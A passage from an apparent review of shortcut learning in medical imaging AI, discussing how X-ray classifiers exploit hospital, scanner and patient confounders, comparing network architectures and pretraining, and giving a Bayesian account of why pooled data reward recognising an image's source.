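To test whether the image model depended on these variables, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set and left the model as it was. For each of the 207 fracture images, they selected an image without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible. They first matched patients on age and sex, then on all five patient variables, and finally on the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken as well. If the model detected broken bone, it should still separate the matched images. The study's preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture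 using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), gives the numbers of false alarms:

| How the team chose images without fractures | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 49 of 209 (23%) |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 (34%) |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 95 of 209 (45%) |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 128 of 204 (63%) |

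The model found about three quarters of the fractures in every version. But it raised more false alarms as the patients without fractures became more similar to those with fractures, and after full matching it did no better than chance. This is strong evidence that its diagnoses depended on the matched variables, although it doesn't show which ones mattered most. Matching patients on symptoms also equalised the odds of fracture on the two most used scanners. Badgeley and colleagues think this suggests that the hospital had sent patients with different symptoms to different machines.

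This model was not tested at another hospital. Recognising a particular scanner would probably not help it there. But injured patients get urgent X-rays at most hospitals, so any trace of urgency in the image, such as an awkwardly positioned patient, could still help it.

The model was also a weak fracture detector. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per image and trained only the final step on X-rays, with just 572 fractures. They suggest that with so few examples, the variables associated with fractures may have been easier to learn than the fractures themselves.

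They then ran the same test on a much stronger detector, which Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. This is the model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found to be weaker on subtle fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 both on randomly chosen images and after matching, though the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on. Its training set had about twice as many images, all from emergency patients, and 12% of them showed a fracture. The model also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept much more detail. Any of these differences could explain why it did not depend on the confounders, and Badgeley and colleagues could not separate their effects.

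### Knee X-rays and beer

Researchers can also test how much confounders can contribute by training a network to predict something an X-ray can't show. Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health did this in 2024 with over 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. According to *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025), their networks achieved an AUC of 0.63 for predicting which patients avoided refried beans and 0.73 for predicting which avoided beer.

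*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites this result soon after warning that networks can find chance associations even in random numbers. Hill and colleagues reject chance as the explanation and argue that the networks used markers from the clinical sites and differences between X-ray machines. An earlier study by the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), makes this plausible. Using the same collection, they identified the clinical centre from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes varied considerably between centres. If eating habits vary too, recognising the centre helps to predict them.

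Some of the beer result may come from the patients themselves. Men and women differ in how much they drink and in the size of their knees, so a network could use sex as a cue. This cue would also work at a new hospital, unlike the look of one centre's X-rays.

The group had only slight success in removing the confounders. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* quotes Hill as saying that when they prevented the network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. The network could also predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

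Implausible labels are a useful check because nobody can mistake the result for a medical discovery. If a network predicted future knee pain from these images with an AUC of 0.70, researchers might conclude that it had found an early sign of disease. The beer result shows that they would need more evidence. But the 0.73 for beer isn't a fixed baseline for other labels, because pain may be more or less closely associated with the confounders than beer is.

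### Sex, projection and race at new hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors used the patients' positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Part of the detectors' external AUC may therefore have come from positioning. The researchers also found that networks could recognise sex and projection at new hospitals, but they did not show that a COVID-19 detector used sex.

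Race is a more surprising example, because radiologists generally believe they can't identify it from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from Emory University. When they tested each network on the other two collections, the AUCs for Black patients were between 0.96 and 0.98, according to the preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021).

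The team couldn't find out how the networks recognised race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. Networks trained on images from one type of machine or one hospital also recognised race well, so differences in equipment probably don't explain this.

Results for heart ultrasound were different. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, predictions of age and sex worked across institutions but predictions of race did not, and the networks seemed to infer race from known confounders. The two studies used different kinds of image, so both results may be right.

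Banerjee and colleagues also examined a network trained only to detect disease. They froze it, trained a new final layer to predict race from its embeddings and got an AUC of 0.86. The embeddings therefore contained information about race, but this doesn't show that the network used that information to detect disease. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a model could make more errors for Black patients, and that a radiologist looking at the same X-ray would have no way of noticing. They cite earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients. They say that the ability to recognise race is not itself the problem. Comparing error rates between groups can reveal unequal errors whether or not the model used race.

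### When a cue is legitimate

Doctors use much of this information themselves, so a network that recognises age or sex is not necessarily making a mistake. Hip fractures are more common in older people, so a doctor who sees a doubtful line on the bone is right to consider the patient's age. A simple model by Sourget and colleagues predicted several chest conditions fairly well from only birth year, sex and projection.

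Whether such a cue is legitimate depends on how people use the prediction. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working without a doctor can benefit from patient and hospital variables. But a doctor who already knows those variables and also uses the system's prediction may count the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of patients who get a hip X-ray have a fracture, and a recent fall triples the odds. A doctor who knows about the fall should estimate the risk at 8.5%. If the network has detected signs of the same fall and triples the odds again, the doctor may arrive at 22% without any evidence from the bone itself.

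Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient and hospital variables as if they were independent. The AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that accounted for the overlap. Assuming independence barely worsened the ranking of patients, but the main danger of counting evidence twice is that the estimated risks will be too high, which AUC doesn't measure.

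A chest drain, by contrast, appears after someone has made the diagnosis. A researcher counting past pneumothoraces in an archive could reasonably use drains as evidence, but relying on them is an error in a system meant to alert doctors to new cases, however well it performs in tests. An urgent order falls in between. It reflects a doctor's real suspicion, but that doctor learns nothing new from it, and it would stop being informative if the hospital began to mark every order as urgent.

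### External tests, subgroups and missing records

The drain results support DeGrave and colleagues' warning against relying on external tests alone. External tests are still worth running because they can reveal when a model depends on the lettering or image processing used at its training hospitals.

For a single suspected cue such as a drain, researchers can report the results with and without it. Doing this on external images too, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did, is more informative than either test alone. Matching is better when several cues vary together. In the hip study, matching on age and sex lowered the AUC by only 0.01, so a team that stopped there might have thought the model was sound. Full matching makes the test set much smaller, however, and left only 411 of the study's 5,970 test images.

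Both methods need records that many datasets lack. To check for the confounders described here, researchers would need the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the department, the urgency of the order, the machine and the projection. They would also need to know which tubes are visible and whether the X-ray was taken before or after treatment. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public collections didn't include the hospital variables or the details of how each image was taken.

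Some teams now use a second network to fill in the missing labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that was 97.1% accurate on held-out NIH images. The detector then labelled all the images from other hospitals, and nobody checked those labels by hand. For CheXpert, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* used a drain detector with an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, and kept only its most confident predictions. Errors in such labels can hide a shortcut. If some images labelled "no drain" do show a drain, the model will appear to perform better on untreated patients than it does.

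Test images can't be divided by a property that nobody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that the standard method of comparing recorded subgroups therefore overlooks failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image itself. An alternative is to group images by their embeddings, which largely separated pneumothoraces with drains from those without. But when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on X-rays of arms and hands, metal implants were about equally common in the groups with many errors (29%) and few errors (26%). Someone also still has to examine the groups to work out what the images in each have in common.

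## Experiments that changed the architecture

Many of the networks described so far were DenseNet-121s, including those that Zech and colleagues used to detect pneumonia, DeGrave and colleagues used to detect COVID-19, and Sourget and colleagues used in their masking study. If this design were unusually prone to learning confounders, a network with a different design trained on the same images should do better at new hospitals.

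### Simpler networks on the merged COVID-19 data

DeGrave and colleagues trained two simpler models on the two merged datasets behind their COVID-19 detectors, because earlier work had suggested that networks able to fit more complicated patterns may be more likely to learn confounders. The first was AlexNet, which has only eight layers. The second was a logistic regression on 1,024 numbers that a DenseNet-121 computed from each X-ray. The DenseNet had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its weights were kept fixed, so training on X-rays determined only how much each number counted towards the diagnosis.

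Neither model reduced the generalization gap, which had been 0.23 and about 0.30 in AUC for the original DenseNet-121.

The logistic regression is the more informative of the two because all of its features were learned from photographs. A weighted sum of these features produced a gap at least as large as the full network's. If shortcuts caused the gap, general-purpose image features already carry enough information about the source, and a network doesn't need to develop special detectors for markers or scanners during training.

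The AlexNet comparison is harder to interpret because AlexNet started from random weights and the DenseNet from ImageNet weights, so the two differed in both architecture and training history. All three models also used convolution. Equal gaps don't prove that the models used the same cues, since one network could rely on the laterality marker and another on the brightness of the image borders, and both could fail equally badly at a new hospital.

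Janizek told Physics World that researchers focus heavily on new architectures, but that the team had found these had "a limited impact", whereas collecting better data had a "very sizable" one. The experiments support the claim about architectures better than the claim about data. Dataset II, the team's attempt at better data, also left a large gap, probably because its positives and negatives still came from different archives.

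Ben Ahmed and colleagues also compared two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, each with two ways of adapting the pretrained weights. All four versions did very well on new patients from the training sources. The team tested only ResNet-50 on unseen sources, so the AUCs of 0.38 and 0.63 don't show whether VGG-16 would have failed in the same way.

### Sixteen convolutional networks

DeGrave and colleagues cite a broader comparison to support the claim that architecture matters little. In *Comparing different deep learning architectures for classification of chest radiographs* (2020), Bressem, Adams and colleagues trained sixteen convolutional networks, from AlexNet to the 201-layer DenseNet-201, on each of two datasets. They wanted to know whether hospitals with limited computing power could use smaller networks, and did not set out to study shortcuts.

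On CheXpert, the networks learned to detect five common findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The AUC for all findings together ranged from 0.839 for AlexNet to 0.882 for ResNet-152 with the better of two training settings. Deeper networks generally did slightly better. But the test set had only about 200 X-rays, and AlexNet came second by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the flagged images are truly positive.

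The other dataset combined 196 COVID-19 images with 46,558 images of normal lungs or other pneumonia. Every network had an overall AUC of at least 0.98 on it. For COVID-19 alone, AlexNet reached 0.994 and most of the larger networks reached 1.000. Bressem and colleagues call the dataset the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which is the formal name of GitHub-COVID. That collection had only 408 images when DeGrave's team used it, so nearly all the negatives probably came from other archives.

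Sixteen different networks all detected COVID-19 more accurately than an enlarged heart, which is suspicious because COVID-19 is hard to diagnose from an X-ray. The most likely explanation is that an image's source nearly determined its label and that all sixteen networks could recognise the source. The study doesn't prove this, because all its test images came from the same collections as the training images.

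With only 15 COVID-19 images, the test set could not have ranked the architectures by how well they detect COVID-19. If AlexNet ranked 14 of those images above every negative image and just one below 9% of the negative images, its AUC would be 0.994. When every network scores close to 1 on an internal test, the test can't show which ones rely less on confounders.

### COVID-19 detectors with the lungs covered

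*Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) added the external tests that Bressem's comparison lacked. The study trained every model on the same confounded dataset, with 184 COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID and 5,000 negatives from CheXpert. Two of the designs, DarkCovidNet and Deep-COVID, came from heavily cited COVID-19 papers. DarkCovidNet is a network modified to pick up small differences in an image, which its designers argued would help it recognise subtle signs of disease. Deep-COVID is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Haynes and colleagues also trained a plain network with four convolutional layers and three DenseNet-121 models with different pretraining.

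The most useful external set has 426 positive and 426 negative X-rays, all PA (back-to-front) and from one hospital in Granada, Spain, in the same period, so recognising the hospital or the projection can't help a model there. A larger set has 1,752 positive and 671 negative images from Valencia and several countries outside Spain. The positives in a third set come from the same collection as the training data, so the table below excludes that set.

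The team also placed a black box over the lungs in the internal test images. As a control, they covered a random part of each image instead. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Internal | Several countries | Granada | Random area covered | Lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Deep-COVID (ResNet-18) | 0.989 | 0.677 | 0.609 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
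| Four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121, NIH X-rays | 0.629 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet-121, X-rays including COVID-19 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |

The four models without X-ray pretraining each have a different architecture, and all performed poorly on the Granada images, with AUCs between 0.505 and 0.609. DarkCovidNet separated the internal images perfectly but did no better on the Granada images than the four-layer network. Its special design did not lead it to learn signs of disease that generalised to images from elsewhere.

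These four models also kept AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91 with the lungs covered, so they could recognise the COVID-19 images from what remained, such as the edges of the frame. Some of these AUCs may be too low, because the box covering the lungs sometimes hid a laterality marker too. Haynes and colleagues conclude that architecture had little effect on how well the models generalised.

Their comparison isn't perfectly controlled. They trained only the final layer of Deep-COVID but eventually trained all the layers of the DenseNets. They also used histogram equalization only on the models whose results it improved. These choices could explain a difference of 0.1 between two designs in Granada, but they don't as easily explain why all four did poorly.

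The three DenseNets allow a better comparison because they have the same architecture and went through the same final training. Pretraining on NIH X-rays, rather than on photographs alone, raised the AUC in Granada from 0.571 to 0.743, a larger difference than any between the four architectures. However, the NIH-pretrained model barely learned the internal task, with an AUC of 0.629, so it was stable partly because it had little performance to lose. It had been pretrained to separate pneumonia from normal lungs and may have continued to detect pneumonia in general.

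The last model in the table doesn't have this weakness. Wehbe and colleagues had pretrained it on NIH X-rays and then on a private clinical dataset with over 3,000 COVID-19 images. After the final training, its internal AUC was 0.881. With the lungs covered, it kept 31% of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), measured against the random-area control, while the ImageNet version kept 90%. Much of the improvement may come from the extra COVID-19 images, but those images changed the model's behaviour without any change to the network's design.

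This model's AUC in Granada rose from 0.637 before the final training to 0.772 afterwards, so training on a badly confounded dataset doesn't always make a network worse at new hospitals. A model that has already learned useful signs of disease may still gain from such training, perhaps because it adjusts the model to differently processed images.

### A planted cue and two kinds of pretraining

In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) planted the cues themselves, whereas nobody knew exactly which cues the models used in Haynes's experiment. They compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images that contains no X-rays, using four convolutional designs: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, InceptionV3 and InceptionResNetV2.

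Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks to detect lung masses in chest X-rays from the NIH and in CT slices from another collection. They added a cue to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. The cue was either a small text tag or smoothing or noise too faint to see. At test time, they reversed the association, adding the cue to every negative image. A network that ignores the cue keeps its AUC in this test, while the AUC of one that uses only the cue falls to 0.

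In the CT images, the AUC of the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the association with the tag increased to 100%. The RadImageNet version's AUC fell to 0.22. With smoothing as the cue, the ImageNet version's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01, while the RadImageNet version's fell only from 0.83 to 0.60. In X-rays, tags and smoothing also affected the ImageNet networks more.

Medical pretraining gave only limited protection against the third cue, added noise. RadImageNet helped somewhat in CT, but in X-rays both versions relied heavily on the noise. The team suggests that networks pretrained without X-rays had not learned features that resist the grainy noise found in them.

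A more realistic test used the patient's sex as the cue for collapsed lung tissue. RadImageNet still did better when the association reversed, but by only 0.12 on average.

These results are stronger evidence than a drop in performance at a new hospital. The team changed only the planted cue in the test (or, in the last case, the mix of patients), which shows that the predictions depended on it. Juodelyte and colleagues report detailed results only for ResNet-50, but say they saw similar results with the other three architectures. Changing the pretraining made a clear difference to how the models responded to the cues.

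The protection was far from complete, since an AUC of 0.22 means the tag still often outweighed the lung mass. The team also deliberately trained on small sets of 248 X-rays and 500 CT slices, which may have been too few for the networks to learn the disease well. The effect could be larger or smaller with tens of thousands of images.

It is uncertain why ImageNet pretraining does worse. The researchers suggest that letters help networks recognise some photographs, such as those of computer keyboards, so a pretrained network may already have features that respond to text. That wouldn't explain the results for smoothing, which adds no letters. In the CT experiment, networks that started from random weights also deteriorated about as much as those pretrained on ImageNet, so the problem doesn't require pretraining on photographs. The more likely explanation is that medical pretraining makes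 features of the disease easier to learn.

Medical pretraining doesn't make a network robust to every change. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) compares the features of several pretrained networks on medical images. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, RadImageNet features were better for classification than ImageNet features on all four datasets, but they ranked last or nearly last in stability when image intensity changed. The study didn't test for confounders, so it doesn't contradict Juodelyte's results. But it suggests that features good at detecting disease can still carry plenty of information about contrast and brightness.

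### Are vision transformers different?

The brain MRI study also included vision transformers (ViTs), but the other comparisons used only convolutional networks. Juodelyte and colleagues expected transformers to behave similarly but left testing this to later work. The models that Zhang and colleagues used to detect shortcuts included a ViT. Their results show that a ViT can detect differences in contrast and sharpness, but not that it would use them in a diagnosis.

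Some evidence from outside medicine favours transformers. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) compared them with popular convolutional networks on three benchmark datasets with known confounders. The transformers relied less on the confounders, provided they had been pretrained on a large enough dataset. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this mainly to better learning from the training examples in which the usual association doesn't hold.

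If this explanation is right, a ViT could achieve only so much with the merged COVID-19 datasets, because there are no exceptions to learn from where confounding is complete. The advantage should matter more for data like that of Zech and colleagues, where each hospital had patients with and without pneumonia. The condition about pretraining also suggests that the result is not purely an effect of architecture.

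A fair comparison on X-rays would use the same pretraining images and the same preprocessing for both kinds of network. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* points out that the software used with its ViTs rescales each image's intensities before the image reaches the network, which largely cancels a change in overall brightness. A ViT could then appear to resist a brightness cue that preprocessing had already removed, and a convolutional network with the same preprocessing might do equally well.

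### Attention to the corner of the X-ray

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the parts of the network that respond to printed text. Each layer of a vision transformer (ViT) runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the image patches, and the next steps draw more information from patches with a higher weight. The study's main network, ViT-Base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The researchers measured the weights that all 144 heads used to collect information for the final prediction.

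On the first X-ray examined, one attention head in the eighth layer gave a weight of 0.346 to a single patch in the top left corner, which contained the text "D CLINO". An even distribution would have given each of the 196 patches about 0.005. The highest weight any other head gave to a single patch was 0.124.

They then ran the network on 200 images from GitHub-COVID. For each image, they divided the head's average weight in the top left corner (3 × 3 patches) by its average weight in the centre (6 × 6 patches), and called the head's behaviour "spurious" if the ratio was above 2. It was above 2 for 123 of these images (62%) and for 79% of 200 NIH images. They repeated the search in two other transformers with the GitHub-COVID images and found a similar head in each, with rates of 88% in DeiT-Base and 80% in ViT-Large.

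The effect is smaller on average than the first example suggests. In the 123 images, the nine corner patches had an average weight of 0.0164 each, or about 15% of the head's attention in total. The paper states that the head places 34.6% of its attention on annotations in 62% of the images, but the 34.6% figure comes from a single X-ray. The centre is also an imperfect stand-in for the lungs, since it includes the spine and much of the heart.

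To check that the corner's content attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled the corner with texture from its surroundings. The head then attended less to the corner in 79% of the images. Attention to the centre increased by 52% on average in the "spurious" group but hardly changed in the other images. This is good evidence that the head was responding to something in the corner, but not that it responds specifically to text. When they covered the corner with plain grey instead, the head attended more to it, apparently because the grey square contrasted with the rest of the image.

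The researchers tested whether the head affected diagnoses, and the result was negative. They switched it off in a ViT trained on CheXpert to distinguish between four conditions and normal X-rays. The predicted diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the "spurious" images and 5.2% of the others, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.340). When they switched off two more heads as well, about 10% of all diagnoses changed, again with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.532). In a second classifier, which detects pneumonia, removing the first head changed only one diagnosis in 200.

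Muhumuza and Kalenzi interpret this to mean that other parts of the network also carry the information about the text, so it survives without the three heads. That is possible, because transformers often spread information over many heads. They also argue that the three-head experiment rules out a weak signal, but it can't, because a network that makes no use of the text would produce the same result.

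The choice of the two extra heads further weakens the argument. The researchers selected them because they concentrated their attention on few patches, but neither gave any single patch a weight much above 0.09. Both heads attended over much shorter distances than the first head, and the paper doesn't report how often they attended to the corner. If they never carried information about the text, removing them doesn't test for redundancy.

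A simpler explanation is that the first head responds to the corner but contributes little to the diagnosis, since a model can encode a cue without using it. The results fit this explanation at least as well as redundancy, but they don't establish either one. Only 10 diagnoses changed in the first test, so the test could have missed a difference of about six percentage points between the groups. The paper also gives no attention measurements for the two classifiers, so the head may have behaved differently in them.

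The heads may also reflect a general tendency of vision transformers to put heavy attention on patches with little information, such as plain background, possibly to store information about the whole image. The 62% comes from a network trained only on photographs, so the head can't have learned its behaviour from an association between hospital text and disease. The presence of similar heads in three transformers also fits a general tendency. But the head's attention changed with the content of the corner, which is difficult to explain if it only used empty patches for storage. A head that learned from photographs to respond to strong contrast would fit the evidence better.

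Little research has examined how this behavior affects medical classifiers. *Beyond Classification* (2026) describes a related risk, that a ViT's summary of the whole image can support a correct diagnosis but have little connection to the diseased area. It calls the question of whether such shortcuts arise in medical images "underexplored".

Fine-tuning did not remove the corner attention. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained all 12 layers on X-rays, 121 of the 123 "spurious" images were still classed that way. They suggest that fine-tuning may even strengthen the behaviour, because the overall rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. But the rise amounts to two images, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. They also used only 200 images and a low learning rate, so the training may have been too brief to change an existing head. They acknowledge the small dataset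 and propose a better experiment that would train one network on images with consistent text and another on images without it.

The researchers had already painted out the corner of each X-ray, but they measured only attention. A quicker test would have been to give the original and edited images to the two classifiers and compare the diagnoses. If the text influences the diagnosis through other parts of the network, removing it from the image should change some predictions even though removing the heads made no difference. The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues worked this way, and it detected a large effect using only the model's output. This is a good reason to doubt Muhumuza and Kalenzi's claim that tests of a model's output can't find such shortcuts.

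## Why different architectures learn the same confounder

Networks as different as AlexNet and DenseNet-121 had similar generalization gaps after training on the same confounded X-rays. This is probably because the training data determine which predictions have the lowest loss. If the hospital can be identified from the image and helps predict the label, the predictions with the lowest loss use it, whichever network makes them.

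### How a hospital becomes a confounder

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe such problems in *Causality matters in medical imaging* with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A confounder is a common cause of two things, and makes them associated even if neither affects the other. In their example, sunlight damages skin cells and changes vitamin D levels. Vitamin D levels therefore help predict skin damage, but taking supplements would not affect the damage.

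In a pneumonia dataset pooled from several hospitals, the disease affects the image because pneumonia whitens part of the lung. The hospital also affects the image, through its scanners, markers and processing. It affects the label too, because hospitals see different patients and may label them by different rules. A classifier that infers the label from the image can therefore use signs of the disease or signs of the hospital.

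The second route exists only if the hospital affects both the image and how common the disease is. Castro and colleagues call a difference in equipment or protocol "acquisition shift" and a difference in how common the disease is "prevalence shift". If two hospitals have different scanners but the same prevalence, recognising the scanner doesn't help to predict pneumonia. A network also can't use a difference in prevalence if nothing in the images shows which hospital they came from.

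Castro and colleagues give a similar example with prostate MRI. Researchers collect high-resolution scans, mostly of younger men, while ordinary clinics use weaker scanners and see men of other ages. A model trained on both kinds of scan could then learn to predict cancer risk from image quality.

### The best prediction when the image reveals its source

Suppose a share $q$ of the training images that look like a certain X-ray are labelled pneumonia. If the network outputs $p$ for them, its average cross-entropy loss is $-[q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)]$, which is lowest when $p=q$. The best output for an image $x$ is therefore $P(y=1\mid x)$, the probability that a training image like it is labelled pneumonia.

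Now suppose that the image reveals its source $s$, where the prevalence is $\pi_s$. Bayes' rule, applied within that source, gives the log odds of this best prediction:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(x\mid y=1,s)}{p(x\mid y=0,s)}+\ln\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, measured by how much more common such images are among patients with pneumonia than among those without it at the same source. The second is the log odds of pneumonia at that source before anyone looks at the lungs.

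In the data of Zech and colleagues, the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Before looking at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia were 0.342/0.658 = 0.520 at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988 = 0.0121 at the NIH, or about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai. If a shadow in the lung is five times as common with pneumonia as without it at both hospitals, the best prediction for a patient with this shadow is 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at the NIH. Both predictions are correct for the pooled data, and a network that gave both patients the same probability would have a higher loss.

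When the hospitals have equal prevalences, the second term is the same for every image, so the source adds no information. This fits the resampling experiment, in which the network trained on balanced hospitals did about equally well at those hospitals and elsewhere.

The second term is also constant within a hospital, so it can't change how a model ranks that hospital's patients. This explains why the pooled model ranked Mount Sinai's patients no better than the model trained there alone. The equation gives no value for a new hospital, because that hospital's prevalence was not in the training data. If the network treats all the new images as Mount Sinai images, their probabilities will be too high but their order won't change. If it treats some as Mount Sinai images and others as NIH images, it moves patients up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to their lungs, and the AUC can fall.

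No term in the equation depends on the architecture. A network only has to recognise the source and add a constant to its log odds, which even a logistic regression can do if its inputs reveal the source. As in the earlier example of hospitals A and B, knowing only the hospital greatly lowers the average loss, from 0.33 to 0.22 at the prevalences in the pooled data.

A model gains less from knowing which hospital an image came from when the disease is clearly visible, and it would gain little if the lungs alone were enough for every diagnosis. This fits Compton and colleagues' finding that adding a second hospital's images often made models worse at detecting pneumonia but seldom worse at detecting an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

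### When the source settles the diagnosis

When confounding is complete, as it nearly was in the merged COVID-19 datasets, $\pi_s$ is 1 at one source and 0 at the other, so the second term is infinite. The best prediction is then a probability of 1 or 0, regardless of how the lungs look.

A network could not be this certain from the lungs alone, because some infected patients have normal X-rays. Suppose that half of the patients in a dataset are positive, that a fifth of those have X-rays that look just like the negative ones, and that the rest are clearly positive. A network that made perfect use of the lungs alone would have an AUC of 0.90 and an average loss of 0.27. A network that recognised the archive would have an AUC of 1 and a loss near 0.

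Training on such data therefore favours a model that identifies the source of each image over one that reads the lungs perfectly. A better architecture for detecting COVID-19 would not change this, because only signs of the source distinguish images of infected patients with clear lungs from the negatives.

### Why common designs can all read the source

The argument applies only to networks that can recognise the source. A design that could not detect any trace of the hospital would be protected, much as convolution protects a network from the position cue in the star-and-moon task, but no common design seems close to having this limitation.

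*Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias* (2019) reported that even a simple convolutional network could tell almost perfectly which dataset a chest X-ray came from. Photographs also carry traces of their dataset, even in large collections meant to be diverse. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reported that networks could identify which of three such collections a new photograph came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

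Contrast is an easy confounder for different architectures to learn because they can measure it in a few steps. The first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and one of the simplest such sums is the difference between two adjacent pixels. If their brightnesses are 100 and 110, the difference is 10, and if the hospital's software doubles the contrast, it is 20. Averaging the size of these differences over the whole image gives a measure of contrast, and differences between very close pixels also measure sharpness. A vision transformer begins with weighted sums of the pixels in each patch, so it can measure contrast in much the same way. Detecting pneumonia takes many more steps, because the network has to separate a faint shadow from ribs, vessels and the heart.

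Restricting the network's input helps only if it removes the information that identifies an image's source. Zech and colleagues examined 49 image regions, and most were individually enough to identify the NIH as the source. Dack and Dai could still identify the collection from the heart and lungs alone. When a cropped image still identifies its source, the equation above holds for it too, with the same second term.

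A crop that hides most signs of the source hospital may still leave a useful cue. Suppose the only remaining trace is a slight blur, present in 90% of Mount Sinai's images and 10% of the NIH's, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. At the prevalences in the pooled data, the odds of pneumonia are still about 14 times as high for an image with the blur as for one without it. Removing the laterality marker may likewise achieve little if differences in contrast, sharpness and compression remain.

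### Which cue a network learns first

This argument concerns the best possible predictions, which a network would approach with ample data and training. In practice, data is limited and training stops early, so a network's architecture can affect which cue it learns first and how much it relies on that cue. Several recent theoretical studies examine this effect, mostly in simplified models.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers. For such a network, training error can be divided into independent parts, called eigenfunctions. If training begins with an output of zero, each part shrinks at its own rate:

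$$\text{error}_i(t)=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0)$$

Here $t$ is the training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of that part. The study assumes that images form clusters and shows that features shared by a larger cluster have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

For example, suppose one cluster holds 95% of the images and another holds 5%, with centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions and a variance of 0.1 around each centre. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the error shrinks seven times as fast for the larger cluster. After training, the features still have unequal weights in the network's output, 0.90 and 0.33. This imbalance comes from the variation within clusters, since both weights would be close to 1 if the images in each cluster were nearly identical.

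Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in a ResNet-18 on standard datasets of birds, faces and other photographs. They did not test X-rays, but hospitals may well form such clusters. The features that a network computed from Zech and colleagues' images varied more with hospital system than with pneumonia, and they largely separated Mount Sinai's images from the others.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a cue that adds no information once the real feature is known, such as the blue background in a photograph of a boat. With unlimited data, the best prediction would ignore this cue. But when data are limited and noisy, developers usually penalise large weights (regularisation) because this tends to improve performance on new images from the same source. The paper proves that, in linear regression, the penalty with the lowest test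 loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the cue.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, the real feature and the background, which each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Only the real feature affects the label. Without a penalty on the size of the weights, the model gives the real feature a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. With an effective penalty of 0.5, the weights are 0.53 and 0.25, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. Bombari and Mondelli also show that the number of parameters changes the effective penalty in a simple nonlinear model, so a network's size can affect how much it relies on the background.

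The hospital is a harder problem than the blue background. When disease prevalence differs between hospitals, knowing the hospital adds diagnostic information that the lungs don't contain, so more data would not lead a network to ignore it.

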